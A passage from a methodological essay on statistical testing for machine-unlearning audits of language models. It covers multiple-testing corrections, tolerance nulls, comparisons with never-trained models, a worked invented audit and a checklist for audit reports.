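The null hypothesis for that claim is that at least one attack recovers the tolerance or more. The auditor tests each attack separately at the 0.05 level and declares the model clean only if every test shows recovery below the tolerance. If the null hypothesis is true, at least one attack recovers the tolerance or more, and the test of that attack wrongly shows recovery below the tolerance at most 5% of the time. The auditor can't wrongly declare the model clean unless this error occurs, so the risk of a wrong declaration is also at most 5%, however many attacks there are and however they are related.

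Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) illustrates it with a buyer of upholstery fabric, which must meet separate standards for strength, colorfastness, fire resistance and other qualities. The buyer tests each quality at the full 0.05 level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Berger proves that under mild conditions the risk of accepting bad fabric can come arbitrarily close to 5%. The risk is highest for fabric that barely misses one standard and far exceeds the others. In an audit, the equivalent is a model that resists every attack except one, and that attack recovers an amount of knowledge exactly equal to the tolerance.

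| Claim | Null hypothesis | Rule for k attacks |
|---|---|---|
| At least one attack recovered knowledge | Every attack leaves the model at the floor | Smallest p-value at most 0.05/k |
| Every attack stayed below the tolerance | At least one attack recovers the tolerance or more | Every p-value at most 0.05 |

Requiring a model to pass a test for every attack raises the risk of failing a good model. With a floor of 25% and a tolerance of five percentage points, a model that guesses passes a single test of about 500 questions 80% of the time. It would pass ten independent tests of that length only 11% of the time. To restore the 80%, each test would need about 1,060 questions with ten attacks and about 1,580 with 100. Correlated attacks need fewer questions, because a model that passes one test will tend to pass the others.

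Taking the best score within an attack now hurts the developer. With the same floor and tolerance, a model passes only if it answers at most 37 of 157 questions correctly. The best of 36 independent scores from a guessing model averages 51, so an auditor who tests the best score will almost never pass a clean model. Choosing the settings on separate questions also solves this problem.

### How weak attacks can protect a model

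If the auditor presumes that no knowledge remains, running more attacks can make a leak harder to find. Suppose a model's true accuracy under one attack is 35% on a 157-question test. Tested alone, that attack has about an 86% chance of reaching the threshold of 49 correct answers (31.2%). If the auditor adds 99 useless attacks and applies Bonferroni's correction, the threshold rises to 59 correct answers, or 37.6% (the normal approximation gives 36.4%), and the good attack's chance of reaching it drops to about 28%.

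A developer who runs the audit could exploit this by including many attacks that are unlikely to work. Doing so would not help under the tolerance null, because an extra attack can only add another way to fail the audit.

An auditor who has to use the guessing null can divide the 5% unequally. For example, the auditor could test the attack they expect to be strongest at the 4% level and split the remaining 1% among the other 99. The strong attack would then need 50 correct answers and would have about an 82% chance of reaching that number. The total risk of a false positive is still at most 5%, provided the auditor chooses the split before seeing any results.

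Statistical corrections account only for the attacks that evaluators tried. Passing 100 tests shows only that those 100 attacks recovered less knowledge than the tolerance, so the choice of attacks matters more than their number.

### When metrics disagree

The same attack can also succeed by one metric and fail by another. The optimized prompt that Feng and colleagues tested scored 53.9% by answer letter but 26.3% by written answers. But if the model isn't shown the options, the floor for written answers is near zero, and 26.3% could be a substantial recovery. An auditor should measure the floor for each metric before concluding that the metrics give conflicting results.

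In another experiment, Feng and colleagues took 100 questions from each of the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. For each question, they searched for the shortest added text that would make the model answer correctly, and counted a success if the text was short enough. They used three standards for a correct answer:

- When the right letter only had to be more probable than the other three, RMU and NPO both reduced the success rate slightly.
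- When the right letter had to be the most probable of all possible tokens, both methods reduced it a great deal.
- When the model had to write out the answer, RMU reduced it on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's rate.

An auditor who chooses the standard after seeing the results could therefore report NPO as either a success or a failure. Feng and colleagues recommend publishing results for every format, which makes selective reporting harder. But three formats and three subjects give nine results for each model. If these were nine independent tests at the 5% level on a model without the knowledge, the chance of at least one false positive would be 37%, so the auditor still has to specify beforehand how the results will be combined into a verdict.

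The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with a similar problem when a drug trial measures several outcomes. Its *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) covers trials in which success on any one outcome is enough. For instance, a burn treatment might be worthwhile if it either speeds healing or reduces scarring. The company running such a trial has to correct for having more than one chance of success. Without a correction, ten independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of a false success, would give about a 22% chance of at least one false success.

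Other trials have co-primary outcomes, all of which must succeed. A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. The FDA requires no correction for these trials, for the reason Berger gives, but warns that requiring success on every outcome reduces power. A trial with an 80% chance of success on each of two independent outcomes has only a 64% chance of success on both. The FDA rejects proposals to compensate by relaxing the significance level to 0.06 or 0.07, because this would weaken the evidence for each outcome.

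An audit can follow the same logic. One metric above its own floor, after correction for the number of metrics, is enough to claim that the weights still hold knowledge. A lower score on written answers wouldn't refute this, since a model may hold information that doesn't appear in its answers. To claim that the knowledge is gone, the developer should have to show that the model scores below the tolerance on every metric that matters, and these would be the co-primary metrics.

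If the concern is narrower, a single primary metric may be enough. For a chatbot that the public can use only through text, that could be the rate of correct written answers. For a model whose weights anyone can download, letter probabilities also matter because an attacker can read them. The auditor should choose the metric before the test, for a reason like these. The auditor can report other metrics as exploratory, and these need no correction because the verdict isn't based on them.

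Averaging the metrics into one score also avoids multiple tests, but it can hide a leak. The FDA warns that a combined outcome may mislead if its parts differ in importance and most of the effect is on the least important part. An unlearned model could likewise score well on average because it never reproduces a passage word for word, even if it still reveals every fact in the passage.

### Corrections in published unlearning studies

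One recent study does correct for multiple tests. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) trained a small Llama model on old Dutch literature in translation and used NPO to make it forget some of the works. They compared its output with the originals on 13 metrics. Three measure overlap in wording, and the other ten are a second language model's judgments of features such as style, plot and parody.

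Their results differed by metric. On the forgotten works, exact copying fell from nearly every output to none. The scores for writing style and narrative voice fell from nearly 1 to between about 0.25 and 0.35. The English model averaged 0.18 on these two scores before it was trained on the books, so by that standard some of the style remained.

Scharrenberg and Sun, who didn't run recovery attacks, apply Bonferroni's correction to the comparisons within each metric but not across the 13 metrics. If nothing had changed and the metrics were independent, the chance of a false positive on at least one metric would be up to 49%. The main changes are so large that a stricter correction would hardly affect them, but it could matter for small differences. They also use equivalence tests to check whether the unlearned model is within 0.1 of the model that had not yet been trained on the books. Claiming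 that at least one of the 13 metrics had returned to that level would require a correction, but claiming that all of them had would not.

Other studies often lack a numerical threshold to correct. Łucki and colleagues count unlearning as a failure if any one attack succeeds. That rule calls for a correction, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold to which one could be applied. Song and colleagues planned their main test of which facts would return in advance. The alternative that outperformed it still needs confirmation on new data, because it was selected as the best of several candidates.

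### Attacks added after the first results

Auditors often add attacks when earlier ones fail, which leaves Bonferroni's correction with no fixed k to divide by. Alpha spending solves this by dividing the 5% significance level (alpha) over an unlimited series of attacks in advance. Statisticians developed the method for drug trials that check their data before the end. The first attack could get a level of 0.025, the second 0.0125, and each later attack half the previous level. These levels never add up to more than 0.05, so the auditor can stop at any point. On 157 questions, the first attack would need 51 correct answers, the fifth 57 and the tenth 62. A series that shrinks more slowly would leave more for later attacks.

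This works only if the auditor can't learn the test answers from earlier scores. Suppose an auditor runs 100 attacks on a model that only guesses, keeps those that scored above the 25% expected by chance, and combines their answers by majority vote. The combination will probably beat chance on the same questions, because the selected attacks had more right answers than average, but it would score only about 25% on new questions. If earlier scores influenced an attack's design, that attack should therefore be tested on new questions.

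E-values offer more freedom. An e-value is a number that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It follows that it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time, so the auditor can reject the null hypothesis at 20. For four-option questions, one possible e-value compares an accuracy of 35% with guessing:

E = (0.35/0.25)^right × (0.65/0.75)^wrong.

Each right answer multiplies E by 1.4 and each wrong one by about 0.87. With 50 right answers out of 157, E is 4.5, although the ordinary p-value is 0.032. If the auditor then tests the model on 157 fresh questions and again finds 50 right answers, the product of the two E values is 20.6, which is enough to reject guessing. The auditor didn't have to plan the second round, and can check the product after every question and stop when it reaches 20. An ordinary test planned for 314 questions would have needed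 fewer right answers.

When several attacks use the same questions, the auditor can't multiply their e-values but can average them, however the attacks are related. Averaging lets weak attacks dilute strong evidence, much as Bonferroni's correction does. An attack with 55 right answers has an e-value of about 50, but if nine other attacks have e-values near zero, the average is only about 5.

Under the tolerance null, adding attacks after the first results doesn't increase the risk of wrongly passing a model, but dropping an attack because the model failed it does, and so does auditing revised models until one passes. If a developer submits 20 versions, each with a true recovery exactly at the tolerance, and each is audited independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is up to 64%. The intersection-union argument covers multiple attacks on one model but not repeated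 submissions. A regulator would have to divide the 5% among the submissions and use new questions each time, since a developer could adapt the model to the old ones.

The auditor can prevent much of this by registering a plan before testing. The plan should specify the attacks, how their settings will be chosen, the questions, the primary metrics, the floor, the tolerance and the rule for the verdict. The FDA similarly expects companies to specify all outcomes and analyses in advance, and not to change the plan after learning which patients received the drug.

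An auditor who follows a plan strictly could ignore a dangerous leak that someone finds later. If an unplanned attack seems to work, the auditor should therefore fix its settings and run it once on questions that weren't used to discover it. Because that run is a single planned test, 49 correct answers on 157 new questions are again enough to reject guessing.

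## One audit judged by each definition

This section uses an invented audit, with numbers chosen so that the definitions disagree. A developer says a model has unlearned a subject, and an auditor has 1,000 four-option questions on that subject. The auditor runs the same twelve attacks on the original model, the unlearned model and five models never trained on the subject, and records each model's best score.

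| Model | Before attack | After the best of twelve attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 66% |
| Unlearned | 27% | 44% |
| Never-trained, average of five | 34% | 41% |

The never-trained models' scores vary between models with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The calculations assume that this standard deviation is the same before and after the attacks, that scores follow a bell curve, and that the unlearned model's score would vary as much if the developer trained it again.

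The questions also have to be worded differently from the text used in unlearning. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small language models invented facts and compared unlearned versions with models retrained without those facts. Some unlearned models matched the retrained ones well on the wording used in training. When the wording was new, they still favoured the forgotten facts by an average of 2.82 nats, a factor of about 17 in probability. (A nat is a unit of log probability.)

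### The verdicts

| Definition | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Better than guessing, before attack | 270 right, 274 needed | No knowledge shown |
| Better than guessing, after attack | 440 right, 288 needed | Knowledge remains |
| Above never-trained models before attack | 44 − 34 = 10 points, t = 6.1 | Knowledge recovered |
| Above never-trained models after attack | 44 − 41 = 3 points, t = 1.8 | No recovery shown |
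| Recovery below a tolerance of 5 points | Upper limit 6.5 points | Not shown |
| Recovered fraction | (44 − 41) / (66 − 41) = 12% | Depends on the limit chosen |

Before any attack, the unlearned model's score is not significantly different from guessing (p = 0.078). This is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a model can retain facts that its answers don't reveal. Yang and Yeung deliberately made models that retained the facts but gave the right answers a lower probability. These models passed every test that involved only questioning in 12 of 45 combinations of model and training seed.

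After the attacks, the unlearned model scores well above guessing, even with Bonferroni's correction for twelve attempts. But the never-trained models fail the same test, since they average 340 right answers before any attack. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) check for this problem before judging any unlearning method. Their metric measures how well an auditor can tell deleted records from records the model never saw, with 0.5 as chance. They accept the metric only if models retrained without the deleted records average between 0.45 and 0.55. On a collection of books, retrained Qwen models averaged 0.257, so the usual reading of the metric would have rejected even exact retraining. When Gulati and Wunder took the comparison records from the same pool as the deleted ones, the average was 0.523. The same check would rule out the 25% guessing rate as the floor here.

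For comparisons with the never-trained models, the standard error is 1.5 × √(1 + 1/5) = 1.64 points. The attacked model scores ten points higher than the never-trained models did without attacks, a gap of 6.1 standard errors (p = 0.002). But the attacks also raised the never-trained models' scores by seven points, so most of the gap can occur in a model with nothing to recover.

With the attacks matched, the gap is three points and t is 3 / 1.64 = 1.83. On four degrees of freedom, t must exceed 2.13 for significance at the 5% level, so the result is not significant (p = 0.07), though six more correct answers would have made it so.

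Rittmo and McIntosh describe the same test in *The R package singcar*, for comparing one patient with a small group of healthy people. A one-sample t-test ignores the variation in the single case. Here it would give t = 4.5 and p = 0.006, and the auditor would wrongly report a clear recovery.

The upper limit on recovery is 3 + 2.13 × 1.64 = 6.5 points, so the model does not meet the five-point tolerance. It would have had to score 42.4% or less. The audit is inconclusive because the data are compatible with both no recovery and recovery of more than five points. Inconclusive results are probably common. Among 322 unlearned models that passed Yang and Yeung's test for leftover knowledge, only 28% were statistically equivalent, at the tolerance they used, to a model that had never learned the facts.

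Yang and Yeung set their tolerance at the gap that 90% of comparisons between retrained models stay within. The same approach gives a tolerance of about 3.5 points for the invented audit. A drawback is that when training is noisier, a model can retain more and still pass. If the standard deviation were three points, the tolerance would be seven. In their own study, 38 of 820 unlearned models met the full set of criteria, and 29 of those came from the family of models with the noisiest retraining. When the smallest family's tolerance was applied to every model, only four passed.

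The recovered fraction is 12%, with a 95% interval of roughly −6% to 30% if the original model's score varies between seeds as much as the other scores do. That interval includes 20%, the fraction that corresponds to a tolerance of five points, so the fraction can't show whether recovery exceeds the tolerance either. With guessing as the floor, the fraction would be 46%. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* uses the unlearned model's own score as the floor, which would give (44 − 27) / (65 − 27) = 45%.

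If the floor is the never-trained models' score before the attack, recovery is 31%, but by that measure the never-trained models also "recovered" 22%. Gulati and Wunder saw a similar effect when they gave retrained models a routine update on 200 new records. The models' errors on the deleted records moved 9% of the way back toward the original model's on one dataset and 5% on the other.

### Changing one thing at a time

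The table shows the verdicts if the auditor has twenty never-trained models with the same average and spread, or compares the unlearned model's best attack with the other models' average attack. For the second case, suppose the twelve attacks leave the never-trained models at 37% on average and the original at 65%, with the same spread between models. The verdicts based on comparisons with guessing and with the scores before attack don't change.

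| | As audited | Twenty never-trained models | Best attack against average attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 3 points | 3 points | 7 points |
| p-value for any recovery | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.007 |
| Upper limit on recovery | 6.5 points | 5.7 points | 10.5 points |
| Recovered fraction | 12% | 12% | 25% |

With twenty never-trained models, the comparison with those models after attack now gives the verdict "knowledge recovered", although the unlearned model's score is the same. The auditor can estimate the spread between models more precisely, so the score needed for significance falls from 44.5% to 43.7%.

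Adding more never-trained models would not change the tolerance verdict. Even with an unlimited number, the upper limit would still be 3 + 1.645 × 1.5 = 5.5 points, because there is only one unlearned model and its score is uncertain. If the unlearned model's true lead is three points, or two standard deviations, the chance of detecting it is about 45% with five never-trained models and 59% with twenty, and cannot exceed 64%. In a worked example with a lead of the same size, the *singcar vignette* reports a 58% chance with 15 controls and a gain of less than half a percentage point from each further control.

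The developer could reduce the uncertainty by repeating the unlearning. If five unlearned models averaged 44% after attack, with the same spread, the standard error would be 1.5 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 0.95 points. The gap would be significant (p = 0.007) and its upper limit would be 4.8 points. The auditor could then conclude that the method leaves some knowledge behind, but less than the tolerance.

That conclusion is about the method's average, but the developer will release one model. Gulati and Wunder judge each trained model separately for this reason. They pass a method if every model passes, fail it if every model fails, and otherwise call the result inconclusive. With one of their settings, the averages over three models met the thresholds for targeted forgetting and for general performance, but only one of the three models met both. None passed the membership test.

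Comparing the best attack with the average attack reverses the verdict again, but this time the new verdict is wrong. A never-trained model whose best attack gave a typical 41% would also be significantly above 37% (p = 0.036). With these numbers, about 63% of never-trained models would fail the audit.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* why a larger sample can't fix this. A best-of-many score and a single-attempt score measure different things, much as two-year survival on one treatment and three-year survival on another do. The mismatch can also favour the developer, if the auditor compares the average score of attacks on the unlearned model with the best score of attacks on the never-trained models.

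A three-point gap on 1,000 questions is 30 right answers. Suppose the whole gap comes from 30 questions about one procedure, and the auditor marked these questions as a separate group before the test. General knowledge suggests the wrong answers to them, so the never-trained models get none right, while the unlearned model gets all 30. On the other 970 questions, the unlearned model's accuracy equals the never-trained models' average.

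The verdicts on the whole test don't change, because the totals are the same. On the 30 questions alone, however, the audited model is far outside the tolerance, and the recovered fraction is 100% if the original model knew all the answers. If those questions cover every step of a dangerous procedure, or 30 people's phone numbers, the result for the group should decide the audit. The auditor would still need to check that the 30 questions don't all depend on one fact.

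Choosing the group of questions afterwards would make the finding almost worthless. If five never-trained models each answer 41% of the 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent, all five will miss about 71. A sixth never-trained model would get about 29 of those right, so an auditor who searched for questions that only the unlearned model answered correctly would expect to find about that many even if the audit had recovered nothing.

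*Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) supports reporting results by group. It divides a cybersecurity test into concepts such as gaining initial access to a system. Overall accuracy correlated strongly with mastery of the concepts across eight unlearning methods, but it could still hide particular concepts that a model retained. In one case, a Llama model's overall accuracy of 50.1% suggested partial removal.

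Alongside the average error, Ye reports the share of questions on which one model does better than another, where chance would give one half. This share is not a substitute. If the unlearned model were ahead on all 30 questions and on half of the other 970, it would be ahead on 51.5% overall, which is well within chance variation. The share is better suited to finding small differences spread over many questions.

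### What to state in an audit report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of test items, the exact model versions and the results that would rule a capability in or out. Readers need more than that to check an unlearning verdict. The auditor should state:

- **The claim:** what the developer wanted removed and why, which null hypothesis the audit presumes true, and which results mean pass, fail or inconclusive.
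- **The models:** the exact versions of the original and unlearned models, how many times the developer repeated the unlearning, and whether the auditor rejected earlier versions.
- **The never-trained models:** how many there are, what data they omit, whether other data replaced it, and what differs between them. If there are none, the auditor should name the substitute and its main assumption.
- **The questions:** their number and format, the scoring rule, the treatment of invalid answers, which questions share a fact, and whether any appeared in the unlearning or attack data.
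- **The attacks:** the data, budget and settings of every attack, including those that failed or that the auditor dropped.
- **The selection rule:** how many attempts each model received, how the auditor chose the reported score, and whether the choice and the final score used different questions.
- **The floor:** its value, the models and attacks that produced it, and whether it comes from before or after the attack.
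- **The thresholds:** the significance level, the tolerance with the reason for its size, any correction for multiple tests, and when the auditor fixed each of them.
- **The margin of error:** whether it covers variation between questions, attack runs, training seeds or all three.
- **The full results:** every model's score under every attack and metric, and the results for each group of questions that the auditor defined in advance.
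- **Later changes:** every attack, metric or group of questions added after the first results.

Answers to individual questions would let someone else recalculate every result. If publishing them could help an attacker, the auditor can give them to a trusted reviewer instead.
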